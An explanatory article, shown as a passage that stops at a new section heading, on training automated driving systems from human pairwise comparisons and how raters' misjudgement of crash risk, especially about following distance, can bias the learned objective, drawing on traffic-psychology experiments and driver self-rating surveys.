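# Learning driving objectives from human comparisons when people misjudge risk

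## How comparisons become a driving objective, and what it means to misjudge risk

Developers can train an automated driving system on people's judgements of which of two manoeuvres is better. Suppose a rater watches two short clips of the same stretch of motorway. In clip A, the automated car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 20 metres behind the car in front. In clip B, it travels at the same speed but stays 50 metres behind. The car in clip A arrives only 1.2 seconds sooner, the time it takes to cover the extra 30 metres. The rater picks the better clip, and the developers use thousands of such answers to work out what the car should aim for. These judgements are called preference feedback, and a judgement from an ordinary driver or passenger without safety training is called a lay comparison.

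Someone who picks clip A presumably thinks the shorter gap is safe enough. But traffic-safety research gives reason to doubt that people know how likely a crash is, and watching the clips won't correct a wrong estimate, because neither ends in a crash. Raters who think close following is safer than it is push the car towards too much risk, while raters who are frightened by a harmless merge push it towards too much caution.

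### Why developers ask people at all

Engineers also often write driving objectives by hand. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), these are usually weighted sums of terms for goals such as safety, efficiency and comfort. The survey reports that adding terms makes tuning harder and can send the learner conflicting signals. Ranking rules by priority is also difficult. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, collects 19 driving rules and notes that they allow more than 10^35 possible orders, most of them hard to interpret or justify. Its algorithm starts from a default order and swaps groups of rules until the order matches annotated human preferences as closely as it can.

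Experienced people struggle even with a toy problem. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Only five people worked without special guidance, and they adjusted their weights about 50 times on average. The landers trained with their final weights reached the pad in 20% of trials.

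Some of what matters in a ride is hard to express as a formula. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, give the example of suspension tuning, where a person can easily say which setting feels better although nobody can write ride comfort directly as a cost function. Muslimani and colleagues mention driving style and etiquette as similar cases. A rule-writer also has to foresee unusual scenes, such as a mattress in the lane or a police officer waving cars through a red light, while a rater only has to look at them.

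These seem to be good reasons for asking people, but a single comparison combines a judgement about comfort with a judgement about risk. A passenger is an authority on whether a ride felt smooth, but not on how often a 20-metre gap at motorway speed ends in a crash.

### From pairs of clips to a trained policy

Most current work follows a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied to simulated robots and Atari games. Two neural networks learn together. The policy chooses actions, and the reward model gives each behaviour a score for the policy to maximise. Training runs round a loop:

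1. The policy acts in a simulator and produces trajectories, which are records of what it observed and did.
2. The software cuts pairs of segments from the trajectories and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The person picks one, calls them equally good, or says that they cannot compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit the answers collected so far.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that its behaviour earns a higher total score, and the changed policy supplies the next trajectories.

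Most raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they spent three to five seconds on an average pair. For one demonstration, the researchers themselves supplied about 1,300 comparisons from the driving game Enduro. The agent learned to stay almost exactly level with other moving cars for a substantial part of each episode.

Fitting the reward model requires some link between scores and choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, supplies it:

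P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the total score of clip A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for automated driving, applies the same formula to annotators' choices of which of two trajectories is more ethically appropriate.

Suppose the reward model currently gives the two motorway clips scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69% of raters will choose A. The penalty for each rater's answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer, which is 0.37 for A and 1.17 for B. Training minimises the total penalty, so the difference stays at 0.8 if 69 in 100 raters choose A and rises towards 2.2 if 90 do.

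The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both would change nothing. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value. The score summarizes what raters chose, and it favours whatever the labels favour. When Muslimani and colleagues trained on labels that favoured aggressive driving in a racing game, the learned penalty for collisions fell from a default of 0.5 to nearly zero, though those labels came from driving metrics rather than raters.

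Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so their version of the formula never predicts more than 95% agreement, however large the difference in score. Random errors matter less as answers accumulate. With 100 raters and a true share of 69%, the observed share would usually land between 60% and 78%; with 10,000 it would land within about a point of 69%. But if most of those raters chose A because they underestimate the same danger, they have a shared bias, an error that most raters make in the same direction, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

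The usual checks would not reveal a shared misjudgment of risk either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, only score differences count, and answers are independent, with no annotator-specific effects. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions. But a crowd that shares one misconception about following distance could satisfy all of them. The reward model would fit the crowd's answers well and would also predict the answers of new raters from the same crowd.

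Clips can also omit information that raters need. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large motor torques from their robot tasks because a human watching the video cannot see torque. Two seconds of uneventful motorway driving likewise don't show the probability of a crash, so the rater has to estimate it.

### Comparing and demonstrating

The main alternative to comparison is demonstration. In imitation learning, the system copies recorded driving. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward that would explain the recorded driving. Both need someone who can perform the behaviour. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, turned to comparisons because people struggle to demonstrate some manoeuvres, such as aggressive ones, and to put a number on how good a trajectory is. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative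 Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to plain copying because it captures average driving, and the most common patterns dominate the rest.

It is unclear whether demonstrations are safer to learn from than comparisons. A driver who misjudges gaps will follow too closely, and a system that imitates the driver will copy that. But the driver was willing to keep that gap while in the car, perhaps after a few near misses, whereas a rater approves a gap without being in the car.

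Imitation also keeps a policy fairly close to what people did, whereas maximising a learned score can take it beyond every clip in the dataset. If scores rise as the following distance shrinks from 50 metres to 20, the policy may shrink it to 15. Christiano and colleagues saw a harmless case of this in the game Pong. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Their remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changed. That works when raters recognise the new behaviour as bad, but they may not do so when the following distance is only slightly shorter.

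### Belief, tolerance and the weight of small chances

The rater's choice of clip A could have several causes, and an example with made-up figures shows how they can be confused. Suppose that following at 20 metres adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of a crash over some long period of driving, and that every rater values arriving earlier at one unit. The score of A relative to B is then one unit minus the expected loss from crashes, which is the added chance of a crash multiplied by how bad the rater thinks a crash would be.

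| Rater | Believed chance of a crash | Chance as it counts in the choice | Loss from a crash | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and careful | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 10,000 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Misjudges the risk | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 10,000 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Tolerates more risk | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Neglects small chances | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 10,000 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

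Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the accurate, careful rater chooses A about 27% of the time. The others all choose it 69% of the time, so a reward model fitted to any one of them gives A the same reward advantage of 0.8.

The two raters differ in what would change their minds. The rater who believed the figure was 1 in 50,000 would switch to clip B if told the true one, but the tolerant rater already knew it. Risk perception is a belief about how likely and how severe a crash is, and a large enough crash record could show it to be false. Risk tolerance is the amount of crash risk a person accepts in return for time, comfort or other benefits. It is a value, so no crash record could show that the tolerant rater had made a mistake, though others could object on moral or legal grounds. The people in the car ahead never agreed to the risk, and a regulator may refuse to let a machine act on that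 tolerance.

Safety researchers have long distinguished risk perception from risk tolerance, but Hunter (2002) complains in *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots* that people often confuse the two. Hunter tested visitors to a US aviation authority website, about 400 of whom finished every exercise, and found that perception and tolerance were only mildly related. Pilots who perceived risk less accurately reported slightly more hazardous events in their own flying, while tolerance showed no significant relation to such events. This is some evidence that misjudging risk does more harm than being willing to accept it, though the data are self-reports from volunteers who were pilots rather than drivers.

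Hunter notes that perceiving risk requires judging one's own capacities correctly as well as the situation, since cloud that endangers one pilot is routine for another with the right training and instruments. Someone rating an automated car has to judge the car's capacities instead. A rater who imagines human reaction times may call a manageable gap dangerous, and one with too much faith in the software may call a dangerous gap manageable. Hunter also notes that risk tolerance changes with the goal, citing a survey in which pilots would accept more risk to get home for Thanksgiving or Christmas than to fly medicine to a remote village. A rater at a desk has no trip to make, so the risk tolerance inferred from the rater's comparisons may differ from that of the passenger who later rides in the car.

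The last row of the table illustrates probability weighting, in which a person knows the odds but does not weigh outcomes in proportion to them. The economist Barberis treats this as a matter of preferences, not beliefs. The dominant view is that people usually do the opposite of what the row shows, giving a rare outcome more weight than its probability warrants once they are aware of it. In the motorway example, that would favour hanging back. People also misjudge the probabilities themselves, in both directions. Barberis cites evidence that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur, and Hunter cites a study in which pilots underestimated their own chance of an accident.

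Choices alone may not reveal whether people misjudge a probability or know it but give it a different weight. In *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) consider someone who behaves as though a 3% chance were 7%. A false belief could explain this behavior outside a laboratory, but not in an experiment where the person has been told the chance is 3%. They show that both explanations reduce to the same equation when a single event either happens or does not, and is always bad (or always good). A crash in a driving clip seems to be such an event.

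Their solution needs several possible losses whose order of severity changes between options. In their simulation, 5,000 people bought insurance against two kinds of loss. The two chosen deductibles had a correlation of 0.05 under misperception and 0.70 under probability weighting. Pairs of driving clips rarely have that structure. It would probably be simpler to ask raters what they believe, or to tell them the crash rate and see whether they change their answers. The wording of the question may also help, because "which is more dangerous?" asks for a belief, while the answer to "which is better?" depends on everything in the table.

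### Yardsticks for a judgement

A rater is miscalibrated if the risk they perceive differs systematically from the actual risk, so identifying miscalibration requires a measure of actual risk. Crashes are the obvious measure, but the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model Overview* points out that they are so infrequent and random that identifying a dangerous road from crash records takes a long time. Researchers therefore use surrogate safety measures, which are quantities that stand in for crash risk.

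Time headway is the number of seconds a following car takes to reach the point where the car ahead is now. It is 0.8 seconds in clip A and 2 seconds in clip B. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users meet if neither changes speed or course. For one car behind another, it equals the gap divided by the difference in speed. Both cars in the clips travel at 25 metres per second, so the difference is zero and time to collision is undefined. If the leader slowed to 20 metres per second, time to collision would be 4 seconds in clip A and 10 seconds in clip B.

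The choice of measure can therefore decide whether a rater looks mistaken. *A Short-Term Storytelling Framework for Understanding Surrogate Safety Measures* (2025) notes that time to collision overlooks the danger of close following at equal speeds, and raises many false alarms because it ignores how drivers would plausibly react. The article also describes a variant that assumes the leader brakes as hard as it can while the follower holds its speed. With braking of 6 metres per second squared, this variant gives about 2.6 seconds for clip A and 4.1 for clip B, so it captures the danger in clip A that time to collision missed.

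An expert rating is a judgement by a trained rater who applies written criteria. Traffic engineers have long used something similar. The Federal Highway Administration describes how trained observers record conflicts at an intersection. A conflict is a situation in which two road users will probably collide unless one takes evasive action. An outcome signal comes from what happened: a crash, a simulated collision, or a near-crash, in which only a rapid evasive manoeuvre prevented a crash.

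Outcome signals can take the form of comparisons. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) observes that it is often easier to say which of two traffic situations is more safety-critical than to assign either one a calibrated collision probability. It orders situations using safety-critical events in recordings of everyday driving, so nobody has to label risk frame by frame.

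## Experiments on judging gaps, closing times and the feeling of risk

The rater who chose clip A accepted a headway of 0.8 seconds, and many drivers accept one that short when driving. Taieb-Maimon and Shinar (2001), in *Minimum and comfortable driving headways*, asked drivers on a divided highway in Israel to follow a car travelling at speeds between 50 and 100 km/h, first at a "minimum safe distance" and then at a "comfortable, normal distance" with no intention of overtaking. Drivers increased their following distance in proportion to speed, so their headway in seconds stayed constant. Hutchinson (2008), in *Tailgating*, reports their median headways as 0.7 seconds for the minimum safe distance and 1.0 second for the comfortable one.

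The first instruction matters here because it mainly asks people what they believe, although they may well differ in how much risk they still call "safe".

### What a 0.7-second gap allows

Suppose both cars travel at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), so a 0.7-second gap is 19.4 metres. The leader brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, and the follower brakes equally hard after a reaction time of 1.2 seconds.

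1. While the follower reacts, the leader loses 7 × 1.2 = 8.4 metres per second, and the gap shrinks by ½ × 7 × 1.2² = 5.0 metres, to 14.4 metres.
2. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the follower remains 8.4 metres per second faster and uses up the 14.4 metres in another 1.7 seconds.
3. The cars touch 2.9 seconds after the leader began to brake, at a closing speed of 8.4 metres per second (30 km/h).

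The comfortable headway would not make the collision less severe. At 1.0 second the cars still collide at 8.4 metres per second, just before the leader stops. At 1.2 seconds or more they do not collide. Hutchinson derives the general rule that, if both cars brake equally well, the follower avoids the leader only when the headway is at least as long as the reaction time. This condition does not depend on speed, so it makes sense to keep the same headway at every speed.

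Taieb-Maimon and Shinar also measured how quickly the drivers could brake when fully attentive and ready. A significant portion kept headways that count as unsafe given drivers' reaction times. Headways were not significantly related to reaction times, so there was no sign that drivers who reacted more slowly left more room. Hunter argued, writing about pilots, that perceiving risk includes judging one's own capacities, and these drivers do not seem to have done that. The lack of a relationship would be weaker evidence of this if the drivers' prepared reaction times all fell within a few tenths of a second of each other, since they would then have had little to adjust for.

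Ordinary reactions are slower than prepared ones. Hutchinson notes that simple reactions often take less than a second, but decisions in traffic commonly take two or three. Hutchinson also quotes American road-design guidance from 1973 that allows 2.5 seconds for perceiving a hazard and braking. With a 2.5-second reaction, the follower in the example would hit the leader at 16.5 metres per second, before touching the brake.

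Following closely can be reasonably defended on the grounds that leaders seldom brake as hard as they can, and a driver can often see past the car ahead and react to the brake lights beyond it. Hutchinson thinks this is presumably a major reason why there are not more crashes. A driver who keeps a short headway therefore relies on staying alert and having a clear view. This usually works, which may be why people come to think of the gap as safe, but crash records are needed to estimate how often it fails.

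### Seconds, metres and car lengths

Drivers in the Israeli study also estimated their gap. Their estimates in metres and car lengths were fairly accurate, but they greatly overestimated the gap in seconds. Other researchers had found the same error, and Taieb-Maimon (2007), in *Learning headway estimation in driving*, tested whether practice in traffic could correct it.

The error could explain why advice to keep two seconds has so little effect. SWOV, a Dutch road-safety institute, defends the advice in its fact sheet *Headway times and road safety* (2012) on the ground that two seconds lets most drivers avoid a rear-end collision, mainly on motorways. Ramkhalawansingh and Trick, in *Too close for comfort*, tested the advice in a simulator with 48 young adults. Half had to keep the closest headway from which they could still stop if the car ahead braked suddenly. The other half had to count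 the seconds between the car ahead passing a post and their own car passing it, and keep the count at two. The instruction made no difference, and fully licensed drivers stayed under two seconds in both groups.

The licensed drivers also followed more closely than the learners, and Ramkhalawansingh and Trick suggest that experience teaches people they can follow closely without anything bad happening. But 20 of the 24 licensed drivers were men, compared with 9 of the 24 learners, so experience may not be the whole explanation. If experience explains much of the difference, a developer who recruits experienced drivers as raters will get people who are more used to short gaps, and their comparisons will err towards too much risk.

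A rater comparing two clips does not have to estimate the gap in seconds, so errors in such estimates need not affect the reward model. These errors matter more when the instructions to raters are in seconds. A rater who is told to reject any clip with a headway under two seconds, and has to judge that by eye, would probably pass many clips that fail the rule.

Short headways are common in ordinary traffic too. Hutchinson collects reports of a median of about 1 second on a British motorway and a most frequent gap of 0.5 seconds on a French one. newmobility.news' *Tailgating* (2026) reports that 58% of drivers on Belgian motorways keep a gap of less than two seconds and 27% less than one. These counts can't show whether drivers think short gaps are safe or accept the risk, and dense traffic leaves some drivers little choice, but the counts show what raters are used to seeing.

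### Judging when two cars will meet

People tend to misjudge time to collision in the other direction. A driver can in principle estimate it from the growing image of the car ahead. A car of width w at distance d fills an angle of about w/d. If the distance closes at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of wv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives d/v, the time to collision, so the driver doesn't need to know the distance or the speed.

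Arrival time is hard to judge at long range because the image grows very slowly. With a car 1.8 metres wide and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the image grows by about 1.1 degrees per second at 30 metres, when three seconds remain, but by only 0.1 degrees per second at 100 metres, when ten seconds remain. In laboratory and road experiments, people estimated arrival times of two to three seconds accurately but systematically underestimated longer ones. This error is cautious because they expected to arrive sooner than they would.

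Oddly, people who expect collisions too early also follow too closely. One explanation is that close followers have a high risk tolerance and no false belief. If people judge intervals of two or three seconds well, an alert driver who stays under two seconds presumably does so willingly, while a driver who hangs back is further away than intended.

This is hard to reconcile with the Israeli drivers, whose estimates in seconds were too high at these same short headways. A driver who knows the gap may also still not know how often such a gap ends in a crash. A better explanation may be that the two tasks have little in common. When one car follows another at equal speed, the gap stays the same and the image of the car ahead does not grow. The driver has to imagine an approach that has not begun, so skill at timing a visible approach may help little.

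If that is right, the same panel of raters could make an automated car too cautious in some situations and not cautious enough in others. They would favour braking early for a distant queue, because they underestimate how long the car will take to reach it, but they would still approve of following moving traffic at 20 metres.

### Where the feeling of risk begins

Drivers may go by how a gap feels instead of estimating anything in seconds. Psychologists disagree about how that works. In zero-risk models, drivers normally feel no risk and change speed or path as soon as they feel any. In target-risk models, drivers always feel some risk and adjust their driving to keep it at a preferred level. In *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour*, Lewis-Evans (2012) complains that researchers have rarely tested such models experimentally, and cites an analysis of over 1,400 traffic psychology papers, only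 15% of which used any recognisable theoretical framework.

In 2010, Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis tested whether felt risk changes steadily with headway, as target-risk models predict. Participants steered a simulated car while the software fixed its distance from the car ahead, and after each drive they rated risk, difficulty, effort and comfort from 1 to 7. Felt risk stayed low and level as headway fell from 4.0 to 2.0 seconds, then rose at shorter headways. Siebert, Oehl and Pfister (2014), in *The influence of time headway on subjective driver states*, repeated the experiment at higher speeds. Siebert, Oehl and colleagues (2017), in *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following*, then measured more precisely the headway at which felt risk starts to rise.

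| Experiment | Participants | Speeds (km/h) | Steps in headway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis, 2010 | 40 | 50 | 0.5 s | Ratings level from 4.0 to 2.0 s, worse below |
| Siebert and colleagues, 2014 | 33 | 50, 100, 150 | 0.5 s | Ratings level from 4.0 to 2.5 s, worse from 2.0 s down |
| Siebert and colleagues, 2017 | 38 | 50, 100, 150 | 0.1 s | Risk threshold 1.82 to 1.93 s, comfort threshold 1.65 to 1.71 s |

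In the 2014 experiment, between 18 and 24 of the 33 participants, depending on speed, reported no risk at 4.0 seconds. Participants also rated how often they would crash or lose control if they drove at a given distance every day for two months, and those ratings were also level above 2.5 seconds. The flat region therefore appears in stated beliefs about crashes as well as in feelings of risk. But the answers ranged from "never" to "very frequently", so nobody can compare them with a real crash rate.

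The 2017 experiment used a method from the study of hearing. The gap shrank or grew in steps, and participants said "now" when it began or ceased to feel risky (or, in a second group, comfortable). This method locates a threshold efficiently, but it is weak evidence that one exists, because people asked to say "now" will pick some point even if their unease grows smoothly. The rating experiments are better evidence, but a rating cannot go below 1, so a curve that kept falling gently at long headways could look flat. One hint of this is that felt risk at 150 km/h in 2014 still fell slightly between headways of 2.5 and 4.0 seconds.

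Another puzzle is that people reported risk at slightly longer headways than those at which they stopped feeling comfortable. The difference was not statistically significant, and Siebert and colleagues suspect that waiting for a bad feeling to start is a different task from waiting for a good one to end. Developers can therefore get different answers by changing one word in the question.

### Comparing two gaps that both feel safe

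Where felt risk is flat, preference feedback favours shorter gaps. Suppose raters compare headways of 2.2 and 3.4 seconds, and neither feels risky. With the shorter gap, the car arrives 1.2 seconds sooner, which was worth one unit in the motorway example, so under the Bradley–Terry model 73% of raters choose it. For 2.2 against 2.8 seconds, the advantage is half a unit and 62% choose the shorter gap. The reward model learns to score shorter gaps higher until the added felt risk outweighs the time saved, and a policy that maximises the score will settle near that point.

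Raters who ignore the small time saving might call the two clips equally good. Both would then get the same reward, and another consideration, such as smoothness or cars cutting in, would determine the gap.

None of this is a mistake if the actual risk is flat too. In the braking example, a follower with brakes as good as the leader's and a reaction time of 1.2 seconds gains nothing from leaving a gap of more than 1.2 seconds. An automated car that reacts faster needs an even shorter gap, so a rater who insists on two seconds is being cautious.

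Unequal brakes change the picture. Let the leader brake at 7 metres per second squared and the follower at only 5, perhaps because of worn tyres or a heavy load. The follower now needs extra room that grows with the square of the speed, and the headway required to avoid contact rises with speed:

| Speed | Headway needed (reaction time 1.2 s) | Headway at which people reported risk |
|---|---|---|
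| 50 km/h | 1.6 s | 1.91 s |
| 100 km/h | 2.0 s | 1.93 s |
| 150 km/h | 2.4 s | 1.82 s |

The middle column is calculated for one assumed pair of cars, and the right-hand column comes from the 2017 experiment. People's thresholds hardly changed with speed, so with this pair of cars they would be somewhat cautious in town, about right at 100 km/h and too relaxed at 150 km/h. A reward model fitted to such people's judgments would learn the same nearly constant threshold.

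Differences between raters help a little. The risk thresholds had a standard deviation of about 0.6 seconds. If they are normally distributed around 1.9 seconds, roughly 31% of people would still feel some risk at 2.2 seconds, and their answers would shift the pooled preference back towards longer gaps. But the size of this shift depends on how many raters feel uneasy, which may not match how likely a crash is.

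Below the threshold, people seem to notice changes quickly. Li, Chen and colleagues found no apparent discomfort when an automated car kept a headway up to 5 to 9% shorter than the driver's usual one, but further reductions tended to cause discomfort and make drivers take over. For someone who usually keeps a headway of 1.0 second, that margin is less than 0.1 seconds. This sensitivity protects against a policy that follows more closely than people are used to, but it doesn't help a driver whose usual gap is already too short.

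### When the car ahead disappears

In fog, a longer gap can feel more dangerous. In *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?*, Saffarian, Happee and de Winter (2012) put 27 people in a simulator behind a car travelling at 80 km/h. In fog, the car ahead disappeared from view at about 35 metres. In the automated drives, the software set the distance and the participants only steered. They rated how much risk they felt from 0 to 100%.

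| Gap | Headway | Felt risk, clear | Felt risk, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 0.3 s | 69% | 72% |
| 16 m | 0.7 s | 39% | 47% |
| 21 m | 0.9 s | 36% | 42% |
| 26 m | 1.2 s | 20% | 28% |
| 31 m | 1.4 s | 23% | 31% |
| 81 m | 3.6 s | 8% | 38% |
| 161 m | 7.2 s | 5% | 38% |

In clear weather, the feeling of risk fell as the gap grew, much as in the threshold experiments. In fog, it was lowest when the lead vehicle was just in sight and rose again once the vehicle disappeared. This rise was modest and only borderline significant (p = 0.048 at 81 metres and 0.053 at 161 metres, each compared with 26 metres). Fog had a clearer effect on behaviour. When people controlled the speed themselves, they followed at 26 metres on average in fog and 59 metres in clear conditions.

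A reward model trained on foggy clips at this speed would therefore learn to stay close. Saffarian and colleagues argue that staying close isn't irrational, since a visible leader helps drivers to steer and to notice changes in speed. They advise drivers to slow down instead of dropping back. This makes sense because at 80 km/h, with a 1.2-second reaction and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 62 metres to stop, which is much farther than anyone could see. The people who felt uneasy at 161 metres were right to feel that way, but the danger came from the speed.

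One participant drove at about 40 km/h so that he could stop for an obstacle, which takes about 22 metres at that speed, and fell 4.5 kilometres behind the car he was supposed to follow. The researchers excluded his session because he had lost that car. Comparisons also rule out slower driving if every clip is at 80 km/h, since raters can then choose only between gaps.

The preference for following closely in fog may also depend on having to steer. *Car-following in self-, assisted-, and autonomous driving* (Siebert, 2017) reports a third simulator experiment, with a fully automated car and visibility conditions that included fog and a truck ahead. People preferred longer headways in poor visibility, perhaps because they no longer needed the vehicle ahead as a guide. But they preferred shorter headways at higher speeds, whereas speed had made no difference when people drove themselves or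 had partial assistance. This suggests that passengers of automated cars accept more risk at high speed.

Brackstone, Waterson and McDonald (2009), in *Determinants of following headway in congested traffic*, recorded six main drivers and another 123 who happened to follow the test car on British roads. The six main drivers followed trucks more closely than cars, even though a truck blocks the view of the traffic ahead and so removes the early warning that makes a short gap defensible.

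### Perceived risk as a fitted model

Most of these experiments involved a few dozen people, many of them students. However, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people for *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*. Participants watched short clips of an automated car on a motorway and rated the most dangerous moment in each. The 105 scripted events involved hard braking and merging in various combinations.

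One rating per clip does not show when the danger was felt, so the researchers reconstructed a curve for each event:

r(t) = baseline + Σ wᵢ k(t − τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the scripted time of a manoeuvre, such as the moment a neighbouring car brakes. The function k is a bump that rises quickly and falls slowly, with a shape taken from a simulator study in which 25 people rated risk continuously. The method adjusts the weights wᵢ until the curve agrees with the clip ratings. On nine simulator events held back for testing, the reconstruction differed from the continuous ratings by an average of 0.29 points on a 0–10 scale.

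A neural network then learned to predict the curves from the motion of the vehicles. On events it had not seen, its typical error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 and 2.12 for two existing physics-based formulas. People's averaged feelings of risk are evidently regular enough for a machine to learn, which is encouraging for designing cars that feel comfortable. But a bias shared by the raters would be just as regular, and without crash probabilities to compare with the ratings, we can't tell whether the raters underestimated or overestimated the risk.

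The curves do show that a single rating can hide how long a risk lasts. One clip of steady close following and one of sudden braking had nearly the same peak, at 5.4 and 5.1 points, but their averages over the clip were 5.4 and 2.8. If the chance of a crash builds up with every second of close following, ratings based on the peak will understate the danger of following closely and favour too much risk. However, participants had been told to rate the worst moment, so the match with the peak may reflect that instruction more than how people naturally judge a ride.

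Raters gave the close-following clip more than half the maximum risk score, which also weakens the earlier suggestion that people overlook danger when the gap isn't closing. They do seem to give extra weight to closing, though. When perceived risk was medium and rising, cues such as relative speed and required braking accounted for 58% of the network's attributions, compared with 43% when risk was steady. These percentages describe the network, so they are only indirect evidence about people.

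### What simulators and instructions leave out

The gap people choose to leave behind the car ahead varies widely with the setting. Lewis-Evans and colleagues told people to follow as closely as they comfortably could, and the average was 1.78 seconds. In 2014, Siebert and colleagues told people to keep the distance they would in real life, and the averages were 3.0 to 4.0 seconds. The Israeli drivers, on a real road, were comfortable at 1.0 second. These results differ too much to treat any one of them as the gap people want.

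Drivers in a simulator have no real reason to hurry and cannot be hurt. Participants in the 2014 study also could not overtake and gained nothing by following more closely, which probably lengthened their headways. It is unclear whether simulators raise or lower the feeling of risk. The 2017 paper cites evidence that gaps look more critical in a simulator than on the road, while Saffarian and colleagues cite evidence that people perceive less risk in simulators. Ramkhalawansingh and Trick found headways close to those from road studies, but they compared their "minimum safe" group with drivers who had been asked for a comfortable distance.

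Instructions such as "tell me when the distance feels risky" show when people would call a distance risky, but not what they would give up to avoid that feeling. Comparisons do make people weigh risk against other things, but their choices then depend on both how risky they think each option is and how much they would give up to avoid the risk. The lead vehicles in the threshold experiments also held a constant speed, so we can infer little from those results about real traffic, where vehicles brake and surge.

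Observers have reported headways under a second for decades, including in the 2026 Belgian figures. Three laboratories have found the threshold pattern, although mostly among young adults. The idea that each driver has a fixed personal headway seems less well supported. In the 2017 experiment, people's thresholds at different speeds correlated at about 0.83, but all the measurements came from one session. Brackstone and colleagues recorded their main drivers on separate days and found distinct changes from one day to the next. A developer who wants to learn one person's preferred gap would therefore need comparisons from more than one day.

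## Surveys of how drivers rate their own skill and safety

The Israeli drivers who reacted slowly left no more room than those who reacted quickly, possibly because people have a poor idea of how well they drive. Psychologists have mostly studied this by asking drivers to rank themselves against other drivers. Far more than half usually place themselves in the better half, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. Two conclusions seem to follow from it but need checking: that most people overrate their driving, and that they would therefore approve of manoeuvres that leave too little room for error.

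### Svenson's question and its replication

*Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?* (Svenson, 1981) reports the best-known survey, of 81 people in the United States and 80 in Sweden. Participants sat in a room together and were told that one of them must be the least safe driver there and one the safest. They were also told that nobody knew how the others drove, but that they should estimate their own position as accurately as they could. Each person then marked one of ten bands, from the bottom tenth of the group to the top tenth. Separate groups answered the questions about safety and skill, so each percentage describes only about 40 people.

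In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey online with 1,203 American drivers and preregistered their analysis plan. Everyone answered both questions, comparing themselves with other drivers in their state. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three answer scales: the ten bands, the ten bands plus a "50% (average)" option, or a seven-point scale from "far below average" to "far above average".

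| Sample and scale | Above the median for safety | Above the median for skill |
|---|---|---|
| Svenson, United States | 88% | 93% |
| Svenson, Sweden | 77% | 69% |
| Koppel and colleagues, ten bands | 93% | 91% |
| Koppel and colleagues, with "average" option | 91% | 78% |

On the seven-point scale, where 4 meant average, the mean ratings were 5.5 for safety and 5.3 for skill. The tendency to rate oneself above average is not an accident of one small sample or one scale, although the wording matters. When "average" was an option, 15% chose it for skill and 78% placed themselves above it. Without that option, 91% placed themselves above the middle, so most people who would have chosen "average" seem to have rated themselves higher instead. On both percentile scales, fewer than 10% placed themselves below the middle for either skill or safety.

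The safety question asks people how safely they drive but then tells them to compare their "skill" with that of others, an inconsistency that Koppel and colleagues kept from the original. Some participants may have answered much the same question twice, and the skill and safety ratings were moderately correlated (about 0.5). Older and more experienced drivers rated themselves higher on both.

### Overrating one's rank and overrating one's ability

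Moore and Healy distinguish two errors that people often group together as overconfidence. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, and overestimation is thinking one's own performance is better than it is. Svenson's question is only about how drivers rank against others.

Whether a gap is safe depends on the driver's actual performance. Someone who needs 1.2 seconds to react, but believes they need 0.7, will think a 0.7-second gap is safe even if they correctly rank themselves in the bottom tenth. Another driver may know their own reaction time exactly but wrongly suppose that everyone else is slower, and so overplace themselves without any false belief about the gap. Even a perfect survey of how drivers rank themselves would therefore be only weak evidence that people approve of gaps they could not handle.

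Drivers make fairly modest claims about themselves. In *Comparative perceptions of driver ability* (1986), up to 80% of 178 drivers rated themselves above average on qualities such as reliability and consideration, but they put themselves below "a very good driver".

### Could most drivers reasonably rank themselves highly?

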